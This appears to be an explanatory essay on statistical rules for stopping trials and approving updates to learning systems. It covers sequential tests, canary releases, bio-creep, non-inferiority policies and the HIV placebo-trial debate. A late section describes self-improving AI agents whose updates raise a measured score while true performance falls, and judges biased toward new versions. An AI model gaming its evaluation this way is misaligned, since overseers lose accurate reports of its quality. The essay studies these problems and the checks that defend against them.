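By September 1988, 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly or suffered cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. Board members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and they decided to continue the trial whichever group it was. The result would have crossed the stopping boundary they had just approved, but that boundary was not yet in force.

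By April 1989, 35 patients in one group and 13 in the other had died suddenly or suffered cardiac arrest. The board now asked which group was taking the drugs, and was shocked to learn that it was the group with 35. It checked for mislabelled pills, faulty randomization and harm confined to one kind of patient, found none of these, and stopped two of the three drugs. Of these deaths and cardiac arrests, 16 in the drug group and 10 in the placebo group had occurred between the meetings.

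A formula would have triggered action sooner in this case. But the board's checks established whether the drugs had caused the difference, which no boundary can do. If the dosing tool's success rate suddenly fell, the cause might be a faulty machine in the blood laboratory, and going back to the old protocol would not fix the machine.

### Harm, benefit and futility

Stopping a trial for harm takes less evidence than stopping it for benefit. Investigators who stop for benefit have to convince other doctors to change their practice, while those who stop for harm usually only have to decide that they should not expose more patients. In the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, stopping at the first interim analysis requires an excess of serious side effects of at least 2.37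 standard errors or a benefit of at least 4.33. The stated reason for the difference is that the trial did not aim to prove harm definitively.

Some harms justify stopping even without a preset stopping boundary. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of atabecestat, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, that stopped because the drug was damaging patients' livers, after 557 of a planned 1,650 patients had joined. The investigators had no formal plan for stopping early for benefit, but they still weighed the drug's possible benefits against the danger.

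A trial can be stopped for futility when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues. The SHINE stroke trial stopped for this reason after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 patients, when 20.5% of those on intensive glucose control and 21.6% of those on standard control had done well. Stopping for futility cannot create a false claim of benefit, but it can miss a real benefit. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes beta spending, a version of alpha spending for futility, in which investigators divide the allowed chance of giving up on a treatment that works among the interim analyses.

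The hospital could use all three kinds of rule when testing a new dosing rule. It would return patients to the protocol if there was moderate evidence of harm, and make the new dosing rule standard if there was strong evidence of benefit. If the new dosing rule was unlikely ever to show a useful gain, the hospital would drop it and test something else on the next patients. Because moderate evidence of harm is enough to go back, the hospital will sometimes reject a good dosing rule, which delays improvement but leaves patients no worse off than before the tool arrived.

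### Do early winners look better than they are?

Investigators who stop a trial when its results are at a high point tend to overstate the benefit, because luck probably helped the result reach the stopping boundary. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit and estimation of treatment effects*, compared trials that had stopped early with full-length trials of the same 63 questions. The trials that stopped early reported larger benefits on average, whether or not they had a formal stopping rule. For 39 questions, the full-length trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

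The largest gaps appeared where the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Its relative risk (the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it) could then be less than three quarters of that in the full-length trials. If a drug cut deaths by 10% in the full-length trials, a stopped trial might have shown a cut of more than 32%.

Berry, Carlin and Connor replied in a letter that the estimates had no "substantive bias". Berry part-owned a company that designs adaptive trials, and Connor worked for it, but their objection has a statistical basis.

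Suppose a drug saves 10 lives per 1,000 patients. By luck, each half of a trial shows either 20 lives saved per 1,000 or none, with equal probability, and the investigators stop halfway if they see 20. The stopped trials show 20, twice the true benefit. The rest showed no benefit in the first half, so they finish with 0 or 10, which averages 5. Comparing the stopped trials with the completed ones makes the exaggeration look fourfold, because the completed trials underestimate the benefit. Averaging all the trials, weighted by number of patients, gives exactly 10.

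Comparing stopped trials with completed ones can therefore exaggerate the problem, at least when the completed trials could also have stopped early. This doesn't make the estimate from a single stopped trial trustworthy. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit*, Bassler, Montori and colleagues (2013) maintained that such trials overstate benefits on average, sometimes by a lot when there are few events.

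Some estimates hold up after a trial stops early. In a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after a stroke, the investigators stopped recruiting when 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed follow-up. The estimated benefit was almost unchanged once all 221 enrolled patients had results, but 47 extra patients are too few to show what the complete trial would have found.

A hospital that adopts a new dosing rule when its measured advantage is largest should therefore expect a smaller gain than the one that prompted the switch. It can get a less biased estimate from patients treated after the decision, provided some of them still receive the old protocol.

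### Tests that allow a look at any time

The false-alarm guarantee of an anytime-valid test holds however often people check the results and whatever makes them stop. An early relative is Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945, which factories used for quality control during the Second World War. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test because a trial might never reach a decision. This risk matters less for a product with no end date.

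One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets that the learning system, here the dosing tool, is worse than the baseline.

1. Take patients in pairs as they arrive, and toss a coin to decide which of the two gets the protocol and which gets the tool.
2. Ignore pairs in which both patients reach the target range or neither does.
3. Start with an imaginary $1. For each remaining pair, bet 6% of the current money that the successful patient was the one on the protocol.
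4. Multiply the money by 1.06 after a win and by 0.94 after a loss.
5. Raise the alarm if the money ever reaches $20.

If the tool is at least as good as the protocol, no bet is in the gambler's favour, so the starting $1 can't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%, because if more than one gambler in twenty reached $20 and stopped betting, the average gambler would finish with more than $1. This holds even if the tool changes after every patient.

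Suppose the protocol succeeds with 60% of patients and the tool with 57%. In 25.8% of pairs only the protocol patient succeeds (0.60 × 0.43), and in 22.8% only the tool patient does (0.57 × 0.40). The gambler therefore wins about 53% of the bets on pairs where exactly one patient succeeds. With such a small edge, it takes about 1,600 of these bets on average to turn $1 into $20, or about 3,250 pairs (6,500 patients).

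The table gives the average delay for harms of different sizes, with the best bet for each. It excludes the wait for each patient's result.

| True harm, in percentage points | Patients before the alarm | At 30 patients a week | At 10,000 users a day | Successes lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 620 | 5 months | 1.5 hours | 31 |
| 3 | 6,500 | 4 years | 16 hours | 98 |
| 1 | 58,000 | 37 years | 6 days | 290 |

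The hospital would need four years to detect a harm that a modest website could detect in a day. About one time in ten, detection would take more than twice the average time. Small harms do more total damage before the alarm than large ones, because they go undetected for much longer.

These figures are for a hospital that keeps half its patients on the protocol. If it kept only a tenth, it would need nearly three times as many patients to get the same information. In practice nobody knows the size of the harm in advance, so the gambler can split the $1 equally between three sizes of bet and add up the winnings. This increases the average time to an alarm by at most about 37%.

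An ordinary test that checks the data only once, at the end, would need about 6,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point harm. The betting test would have raised the alarm by then in only about 65% of runs, but it lets the hospital check whenever it likes, catches many harms sooner, and can continue if it has found nothing.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It is a series of intervals, one after each result, and with a stated probability all of them contain the true value. The hospital could build one by running a separate betting test against every possible success rate and keeping the rates that the tests have not yet rejected. The intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. After 1,300 successes in 2,000 patients, a confidence sequence tuned for that sample size would give about 62% to 68%, instead of the ordinary 63% to 67%.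 Conservative UCB relies on intervals of this kind.

A long good period can make these tests slow to detect later harm. Suppose the tool is three points better than the protocol for its first 6,000 patients, then an update makes it three points worse. By the time of the update, the gambler has about 0.03 cents left from the original dollar and needs almost 24,000 more patients to reach $20, compared with 6,500 when starting from a full dollar. The hospital can give the gambler a fresh dollar after each update, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

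### Releasing in stages

A test limits how long harm lasts. To limit how many people it reaches in the meantime, engineers often use a staged release, sending a new version to a small share of users first. They call this a canary release.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for prediction models whose accuracy may decline as conditions change. The system retrains only if a detector has flagged a change, at least 70% of recent cases have known outcomes, and accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but not all three conditions are met, it alerts a person and keeps the current model.

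A retrained model first handles 20% of cases. If it does well enough, it handles all of them for a trial period while the old model runs in the background for comparison. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupt. The new model becomes permanent only if there is also some evidence that it is better; otherwise the system keeps the old one.

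If the world has changed and the old model is now usually wrong, a good replacement should disagree with it on most cases. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough reason to roll back, so the procedure also looks for signs that the new model has broken down, such as giving the same answer every time.

Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that their staged procedure would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but it did when they tested it on eight real data streams and five altered ones. When one retraining counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, policies that retrained freely did best on every stream, and removing the canary stage improved results on 11 of the 13. The staged procedure beat all three alternatives (constant retraining, retraining at every detected change and doing nothing) on only four streams, and only when retraining counted far more heavily.

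This is good evidence that caution can do more harm than good when mistakes have minor consequences. It is weaker evidence about medicine, because the score counted every wrong prediction equally, although a dangerous dose is much worse than a slightly unhelpful one. The rollback check also compares accuracy repeatedly without correcting for the number of comparisons, so it will sometimes reject a good model by chance. The paper acknowledges this and names alpha spending and confidence sequences as remedies.

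With its default sample sizes and a one-week wait for results, the procedure would also take the hospital more than two and a half years, because collecting data, retraining and completing both stages would require about 4,100 patients. The hospital's patients might have changed again by then.

Operators can also test a new version through shadow deployment, in which it receives real inputs and they record what it would have done while the old version stays in charge. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried this with simulated robots over six rounds of upgrades. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the faults that tests in an isolated environment had missed. Robots that upgraded without checks completed 72.9% of tasks, but by the last round 60% of their upgrades were unsafe. With the full set of checks, robots completed 67.4% and made no unsafe upgrades.

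A shadow run of the dosing tool would show which doses a new version recommends, and a pharmacist could spot an absurd one. But to learn how patients respond, the hospital would still have to give them the new doses.

*Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta gradually removes pieces of information that the ranking models in its advertising systems use. The system typically withholds a piece of information from an extra 1–2% of requests each day while the models continue to train. If a performance measure crosses a set limit, the system can pause the change or reverse it automatically. Gradual removal avoided about half of the performance loss that sudden removal caused.

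### Why going back may not undo the change

Rollback restores software, but the people and data around it may have changed. In the robot simulations, rollback failed in about a fifth of the cases where a new version went wrong after activation. Meta can restore a missing input immediately, but its models may have learned to rely on it less while training on requests without it.

The old version may also be out of date. A model from two years ago may do worse now than it did then if the hospital's patients have since become older and frailer. It can even do worse than the faulty model it replaces, if that model had learned from recent patients. An operator who wants a dependable fallback has to keep testing it on current cases.

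People adjust to a new system too. Doctors who have relied on the tool for a year may be slower and less accurate when they return to the written protocol. A customer who left because of bad recommendations won't see that the old system is back.

The effects of a medical treatment can continue after it stops. When the atabecestat investigators stopped the drug, they followed the patients for another six months in case its harms persisted. The dosing tool would need similar follow-up, because a rollback changes only the doses the hospital chooses from then on. Staff would still have to find every patient who had gone home on one of the tool's doses, check their blood and decide whether to change the prescription.

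## Can a series of acceptable updates end in a worse system?

An operator who notices a sudden drop in performance can go back to the old version. A slow decline is harder to stop, because each new version may be only slightly worse than the one it replaced. Suppose the hospital accepts any update to its dosing tool that loses no more than two percentage points against the current version. If the tool starts at 60 successes per 100 patients, ten updates that each meet this rule could bring it down to 40.

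Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. It is a known risk of non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an existing one.

### How to show that something is not worse

No trial can prove that two treatments are exactly equal, because some uncertainty about the difference always remains. Investigators therefore choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that will still count as "not worse". They assume at first that the new treatment is worse by more than the margin, and accept it only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes any loss larger than the margin.

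Suppose the hospital sets a margin of five points and tests the new version of the tool on about 1,200 patients and the old version on another 1,200. At the usual 5% error rate, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 3.3 points below the observed difference. A new version that did one point worse in the test would pass, because its true loss is probably no more than 4.3 points, but one that did two points worse would fail.

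A narrower margin requires far more patients. If the new version is exactly as good as the old one, an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin requires about 2,400 patients, which takes a year and a half at 30 patients a week. A two-point margin requires about 14,800 patients, which takes nine and a half years.

Even with that large test, some worse versions would pass. A version two points worse would pass only 5% of the time, so ten such losses in a row are very unlikely. But a version one point worse would pass about a third of the time. If a developer proposed 30 of these, about ten would pass, and the tool would lose about ten points.

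More data would not solve the problem. Even with millions of users, the test would almost always pass a version that was 1.9 points worse, because the rule permits that loss. Bio-creep can occur without statistical mistakes because the rule allows a new loss at each update and measures it against a version that has already declined.

### Three rules for releasing a new version

Many developers use a weaker rule than non-inferiority. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish three:

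1. Release the new version if its measured loss is within the margin.
2. Release it unless the data show that its loss exceeds the margin.
3. Release it only if the data show that its loss is within the margin.

The second and third rules sound similar but treat uncertainty in opposite ways. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the new version is actually 0.20 worse on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin is 0.05, and the standard error of the measurement is 0.10. The table also includes the first rule and a test with twice the standard error, calculated the same way.

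| Rule | Chance of releasing the bad version | Chance if the test is half as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss is within the margin | 6.7% | 23% |
| No detected harm | 55.8% | 81% |
| Proof of non-inferiority | 0.083% | 0.8% |

Under the second rule, a bad update passes most easily when it is poorly tested. By its own description, the Cursor team follows this kind of rule, releasing Composer updates when it finds no significant regression. How well this protects users depends on how many cases the team tests.

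An average can also hide a loss to one group. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the test cases in advance into "slices", such as languages or groups of customers, and require the new version to pass a non-inferiority test on every slice. In one simulation, 31 slices improved by 0.08 and one got worse by 0.022, just beyond the margin of 0.02. With 512 test cases per slice, this version passed the no-detected-harm rule in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority rule in 2.6%.

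Having 32 slices made the second rule worse at detecting real harm, because statisticians who run that many tests usually demand stronger evidence from each one to avoid false alarms. The non-inferiority rule needs no such adjustment, because a harmful version can get through only if it passes the test on the slice it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are. But a good version has to pass all 32 tests, so bad luck on any one of them can stop it.

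A sound test can also fail when developers try many candidates on the same data. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful versions and released any that passed, they released at least one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate by 100 reduced this to 3%.

If a candidate fails, Zhang and colleagues' procedure keeps the existing model unchanged. This fallback needs no test of its own, because a model can't be worse than itself, but it can also mean that nothing ever changes. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, the researchers had only about 36 test cases for each digit and a margin of three points. All five runs kept the old model, and they did so again when the researchers tried updates that improved average accuracy.

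With 36 cases, the formula subtracts about 41 points from the measured difference, so a candidate would have had to improve by about 38 points on every digit to pass. That was impossible, because the old model was already right about 95% of the time. A candidate that matched the old model would have needed more than 6,600 cases per digit. A less cautious formula would need fewer, but groups of users will often be too small for any test to show that an update is safe for them.

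Requiring proof of non-inferiority protects against a single bad release. Zhang and colleagues point out that the losses it permits in each release still add up, but their experiments don't cover a series of releases.

### Policies that remember earlier versions

In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) imagined a manufacturer that keeps proposing changes to diagnostic software and an automatic policy that approves or rejects each one. The manufacturer may propose anything, including changes that make the software worse. For example, it might want a cheaper version that uses fewer measurements, or a "new" product that is harder for competitors to compare with their own.

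Feng and colleagues judge diagnostic software on two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and does not worsen the other by more than the margin. They picture this as an "acceptability graph", in which each version is a point and an arrow leads from one version to another if that update is acceptable.

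A series of acceptable updates can make a system worse. Suppose an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and lowers neither by more than five points, and the software starts with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but the software is now worse than the original on both measures, so the second update would not have been acceptable as a direct replacement for the original.

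To prevent a series of acceptable updates from ending in a worse system, Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. Their first policy limits the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. It tests each candidate against the earlier approved versions, from oldest to newest, and rejects the candidate at the first failure. Because testing stops at the first failure, adding more old versions doesn't increase the chance of a bad approval.

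The policy limits bad approvals across its tests by alpha-investing, where "alpha" again means a permitted error rate. It starts with a total allowance, which was 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 periods in the simulations. Each candidate's tests use up part of the allowance, and the policy gets that part back when those tests drop out of the window. If the window never ended, there would eventually be almost no allowance left for new candidates. Even with a 15-period window, an equal split would give each candidate an error rate of only about 1.3%, which makes approval harder than at the usual 5%.

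The second policy allows more bad approvals when a manufacturer makes real progress. It names a version a "benchmark" if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark, and it limits the bad approval ratio, which is the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. With a limit of 0.2, the policy allows 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window with no new benchmarks and 1 in a window with four. Dividing by all approvals instead would be easier to exploit, because a manufacturer could raise that number by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions. The policy also uses a second ratio to limit mistakes in naming benchmarks.

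### What happened in the simulations

The paper's preprint, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), gives detailed results for 50 runs of each scenario. In the first scenario, proposals got steadily worse in the zigzag pattern described above. In the second, they improved for 15 periods and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the third, the manufacturer retrained a model on a growing set of patients, starting with only 20, so most updates were improvements. The table shows sensitivity.

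| Policy | Declining proposals, at the end | Rising and falling proposals, at the end | Retraining on more data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
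| Limit the bad approval ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The policy that compared each proposal with the last version allowed bio-creep in the first scenario and lost more than seven points. The policy that compared each proposal with the original prevented this but did badly in the second scenario. Once the software had improved, almost any later version was still better than the original, so this policy approved about 43 versions and lost much of the improvement. The two policies that compared each proposal with all earlier approved versions did well in both scenarios.

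The third scenario is less favourable to the policies. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies prevent bio-creep without much loss of good updates, and by the end of the run sensitivity was within a point of what approving every update achieved. But its average over the whole run was almost ten points lower, so patients who came before the policy caught up would have had more missed diagnoses.

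In a fourth scenario, every proposal was 4% better than the version in use. Approving every proposal produced 19 versions, counting the original, while the policy that limited bad approvals allowed about four. Sensitivity reached about 80% under both policies, but its average over the run was 79.0% when every proposal was approved and 75.3% when bad approvals were limited. Keeping track of earlier versions is therefore most useful when an operator has reason to distrust the updates.

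All of this assumes that the software doesn't affect the outcomes it predicts. Feng and colleagues leave out systems that recommend treatment, so their guarantee doesn't cover the dosing tool. They also accept that no automatic policy can control errors forever and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest, for example, that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

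### When conditions change between updates

Approval policies use past results to predict which version will do better. In one simulation, the ranking of the versions kept changing, and bad updates looked good at times. The policy that limited bad approvals then averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tries to keep a series of acceptable updates from ending in a worse system by letting the software decline to make a prediction. Each refusal carries a fixed penalty, which represents the trouble of handing the case to a doctor. The method considers many approval strategies, from very cautious to very optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have been working. It learns to decline more cases when performance often drops and to approve updates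 faster when conditions are stable.

The method guarantees that the average loss will not exceed the loss assigned to a refusal plus a margin. If a wrong prediction counts as 1, a refusal as 0.2 and the margin is 0.05, the average loss stays at or below 0.25. This limit stays the same when the software changes, so bio-creep can't push the loss past it. However, the proof requires that conditions change by only a limited amount from one period to the next, and the method works only if someone else can handle the refused cases.

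*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee relative to the original locked model. In the fullest version of the method, the original stays in use while a second model retrains on new patients. A short formula combines the two risk scores into one prediction, which at first relies entirely on the original. As outcomes arrive, the method shifts weight towards whichever model has been predicting better. It can always shift weight back to the original, because that score remains in the formula.

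The average loss can exceed the original model's by only a small amount, which shrinks as more patients arrive. Ignoring constants, the bound for a formula with three adjustable numbers falls from about 0.03 after 500 patients to about 0.002 after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of patients, even one chosen by an adversary to mislead the method.

The researchers tested the method on 108,002 hospital admissions, using it to predict which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The locked model gave a patient with the disease a higher risk score than a patient without it 90.4% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for the combination and 92.4% for retraining alone. Retraining alone produced less accurate probabilities than the combination, but the combination's main advantage is a guarantee that retraining alone lacks.

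The guarantee covers only the average over all patients and the whole period. In the simulations, the combined model sometimes did worse than the original for a while, either early on or after the retrained model suddenly deteriorated. The combined model could also do worse for one group of patients throughout if it did better for others. To protect a group, the operator would have to run a separate copy of the method on that group's data, and that copy would take longer to learn.

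### Systems that propose their own updates

AI agents can now rewrite their own prompts, tools and procedures, so they can propose far more updates than a human team could. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) tested such agents on question-answering and programming tasks. When the researchers kept every update that raised the test score, about 46% of the accepted updates were actually inferior. A procedure that controlled errors over the whole series of updates cut this to about 3% and achieved higher final scores than competing statistical methods.

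In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied two agents that analyse data and reach a yes-or-no decision. One decided whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body the same way as a reference product. The other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Each was supposed to say yes wrongly no more than 5% of the time. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposed a change meant to help the agent find more true positives.

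Without any checks, the rate of wrong approvals reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the shopping agent. Sun and colleagues then tested each proposed update on newly simulated data in which the right answer was always no, and released it only if its error rate was demonstrably below 4.52%, slightly stricter than the target. With this check, the highest error rates were 4.5% and 4.4%. The agents still had 82% and 96% of the power they would have had if someone who knew the true error rates had picked the updates.

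The method limits the chance of ever releasing a bad version to 0.5%, however many updates the agent proposes. It divides that 0.5% among the updates, allowing each a smaller chance of error than the last, from about 0.24% for the first to 0.0024% for the tenth. It also runs the same fixed reference analysis beside every new version, so small changes can't build up unnoticed.

The feedback was also useful. In one run, the model proposed checking the shopping data every day, and the repeated checks raised the error rate to 17%. After the test rejected this proposal, the model devised a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence. The final version had an error rate of 4.3%.

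Sun and colleagues could use such strict tests because they could simulate as many datasets as they needed. A hospital can't simulate how real patients will respond to a new dosing rule with the same confidence. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of data the researchers simulated. For the drug agent, they checked the released versions on 690 other scenarios and found error rates above 5% in at most 24 of them, with a maximum of 5.8%.

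### When the score itself is wrong

A large test does not protect against harmful updates if it measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every update in a series can raise an agent's measured score while its true performance falls. For example, an agent might solve ten tasks, but too slowly to earn any points under a benchmark's time limit. Each update makes the agent fast enough to score a point on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from zero to five, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks.

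*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated an evaluator that overrates new versions, as an AI judge might if it is biased toward their style. Each of the 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten proposed updates. Half of the updates, on average, raised the true score by 0.25, and the rest lowered it by 0.10. The rule was to adopt an update only if the evidence showed an improvement of at least 0.05.

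When the evaluator was accurate or added 0.10 to each new version's score, no campaign adopted a harmful update. When it added 0.25, the harmful updates looked like improvements of 0.15, and 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns adopted at least one. About three campaigns would be expected to contain no harmful updates, so the rule failed in practically every campaign where it could. The result depends heavily on the size of the bias, and Lonkar does not present it as an estimate of how often real agents go wrong.

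Lonkar's remedy is to score a separate sample of cases with a more trustworthy method, such as human reviewers or an automatic check of the answer, and subtract the bias this reveals. With this correction, none of the campaigns adopted a harmful update. The corrected rule adopted only 53% to 76% of the good updates at 5,000 cases per sample, but all of them at 20,000.

The correction works only if the extra sample is representative. In another simulation, the evaluator's bias was 0.25 on the main test but only 0.05 on the cases used to measure that bias. All 3,000 campaigns adopted a harmful update, even with 100,000 cases in each sample. Similarly, if the dosing tool's blood tests made new doses look better than they were, treating more patients would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong answer.

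### A fixed reference or a moving one?

The choice of comparator determines how much a series of updates can worsen the system. The table shows the largest possible losses after ten updates with a two-point margin, assuming error-free tests and unchanged conditions.

| Each update has to be | Largest loss against the original | What can happen to earlier gains |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2 points worse than the last version | 20 points | They can disappear two points at a time |
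| No more than 2 points worse than the original | 2 points | They can disappear in one update |
| No more than 2 points worse than any earlier approved version | 2 points | At most 2 points below the best version |
| Better than the last version | None | They are kept |

The last row shows that a moving reference is not a problem in itself. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that if tests establish a minimum gain for every adopted update, those gains add up over the series, with a stated probability of error. If users' tasks change, the guarantee shrinks by the amount of change. But a rule that accepts only improvements rejects a version that is equally good and much cheaper, or one that fixes a security problem without improving the score.

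Lonkar compares each update with both the current version and a fixed reference. The update has to improve on the current version in at least one main objective, and it may not fall more than a set margin below the fixed reference on any protected ability. When the operator wants to replace the reference, a "bridge test" compares the new one with the old one and allows its own limited loss. Protected abilities can still decline over several replacements, but operators have to decide in advance how much loss to allow. For example, if the margin is two points and the operator has replaced the reference three times, allowing one point each time, the system can be at most five points below the original reference on any protected ability.

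Comparing with old versions is fairly easy for diagnostic software, since an operator can run ten versions on the same scan. But to compare a new version of the dosing tool with three old ones, the hospital would have to keep treating patients with all three.

Having few patients also gives the hospital a reason to use wide margins. One test with a two-point margin would take nine and a half years, and the hospital could run six tests with a five-point margin in that time. If it compared each new version with the last, those six updates could lose 30 points in total. Comparing every version with patients who still receive the original protocol would limit the loss to five points, as long as that protocol is still an acceptable treatment.

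## Who decides what the status quo is, and what happens when it moves?

A fixed baseline stops a system from getting steadily worse, but the baseline may have been poor to begin with. If the baseline is bad care, for example, a system can follow the rule and still give bad care. Whoever picks the baseline therefore decides how much the rule protects people, and for a commercial product that is often the company selling it.

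The hospital could compare its dosing tool with at least four things. In this invented example, the current version succeeds with 62 patients in 100 and the tolerance is 5%.

| Baseline | Successes per 100 | Floor | Does the tool pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol this hospital uses now | 60 | 57 | Yes |
| The best proven protocol, used elsewhere | 68 | 64.6 | No |
| The previous version of the tool | 66 | 62.7 | No |
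| No system, with each doctor guessing | 50 | 47.5 | Yes |

A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would probably look at the first row. A patient might reasonably ask about the second, and a hospital deciding whether to install an update would look at the third. Medical researchers have argued over this choice for decades, and the two disputes below show how much can depend on it.

### Local care or the best proven care

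In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine could cut the rate at which mothers passed HIV to their babies from 22.6% to 7.6%. Women took it for weeks during pregnancy and through a drip in labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The treatment became standard care in the United States that year, but it cost about $800 and required medical care that most poorer countries couldn't provide.

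Researchers then tested shorter courses in Africa and Thailand. Most of these trials gave the comparison group a placebo. *Clinical trials in developing countries*, a 1998 article in an Australian medical journal, reports that at least nine had US government funding.

One placebo trial took place at two Bangkok hospitals. Women in the treated group took tablets from the 36th week of pregnancy until delivery, and their babies took nothing. The tablets cost about $50. CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery* (1998) gives infection rates of 9.2% with the drug and 18.6% with the placebo.

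Another trial in Thailand used the long course as its comparator. Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues (2000), in *A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission*, tested a short course that began one week earlier than Bangkok's and added three days of treatment for the baby. They set a margin of six percentage points, the largest increase in infection they thought the savings could justify. At the first interim analysis, 10.5% of babies in the short-course group had HIV, compared with 4.1% in the long-course group, and the investigators stopped the short course.

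The two short courses weren't identical and the women differed, but the results are similar enough to show the problem. A short course did far better than local care but far worse than the best proven care.

The difficulty remains whatever the size of the tolerance, and stating the tolerance as a percentage can hide it. If success means a baby without HIV, the long course succeeded 95.9% of the time. A 10% tolerance puts the floor at 86.3%, so the short course passes with 89.5%, even though it had more than twice as many infections. When failures are rare and terrible, an operator should set the tolerance on the failure rate.

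### The argument over the placebo groups

The directors of the two US agencies that sponsored the trials, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defended the placebo by pointing to local practice. Pregnant women with HIV at the study sites normally received no preventive treatment at all. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, in *Ethical Issues in International Research*, sets out the defenders' case:

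- Women in the placebo group were no worse off than if they had stayed out of the trial.
- A placebo trial needed fewer women and would finish sooner.
- These countries couldn't afford the long course, so a comparison with it would tell them little.
- Governments could give the cheaper course to everyone if it worked.

Angell, in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World* (1997), rejected the first argument. At the time, the Declaration of Helsinki entitled every patient in a study, including those in the comparison group, to the "best proven" treatment. She thought that replacing "best" with "local" would invite researchers to exploit poor countries. She compared the argument to a defence of the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left 412 poor Black men with syphilis untreated between 1932 and 1972. Defenders of that study had also said that the men probably wouldn't have received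 treatment anyway.

A serious objection to any baseline rule is that if local practice sets the minimum, researchers owe the least to people who already receive the worst care. Where patients don't normally get an effective drug, a sponsor that could supply it can withhold it and still satisfy the rule.

The third argument is harder to dismiss. A health ministry that can't buy the long course needs to know whether the short one is better than nothing, and Lallemant's trial could not show that by itself. In *The ethics of clinical trials*, Nardini (2014) describes this as a missing "zero point", because when both groups get an active treatment, nobody sees what would have happened without one.

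The harm fell on identifiable babies in the Bangkok placebo group. About 18 fewer of them would have been infected if they had caught HIV at the same rate as the treated group. But an estimated 20,000 women with HIV gave birth in Thailand each year, and giving all of them the short course would have prevented about 1,900 infections a year at the trial's rates. The Bangkok result came about a year before Lallemant's first interim result, so the earlier answer could have prevented many infections, but only if the government then paid for the drug.

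The disagreement continued after the trials. A 2000 revision of the Declaration called for comparison with the "best current" methods. *The debate over placebo controls continues* reports that the World Medical Association issued a clarification in 2001, which allowed placebos even when a proven treatment existed if there were compelling scientific reasons. *Microbicides Development Programme* describes how other bodies' guidelines also departed from the strict standard. The later version that Nardini quotes allows a placebo for such reasons only if patients face no risk of serious or irreversible harm. HIV infection is serious and irreversible, so that wording seems to rule out the Bangkok design.

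A baseline constraint can't settle this dispute, because both Bangkok groups meet it if the baseline is local care, and both probably fall short if it is the long course.

### When the standard of care is a range

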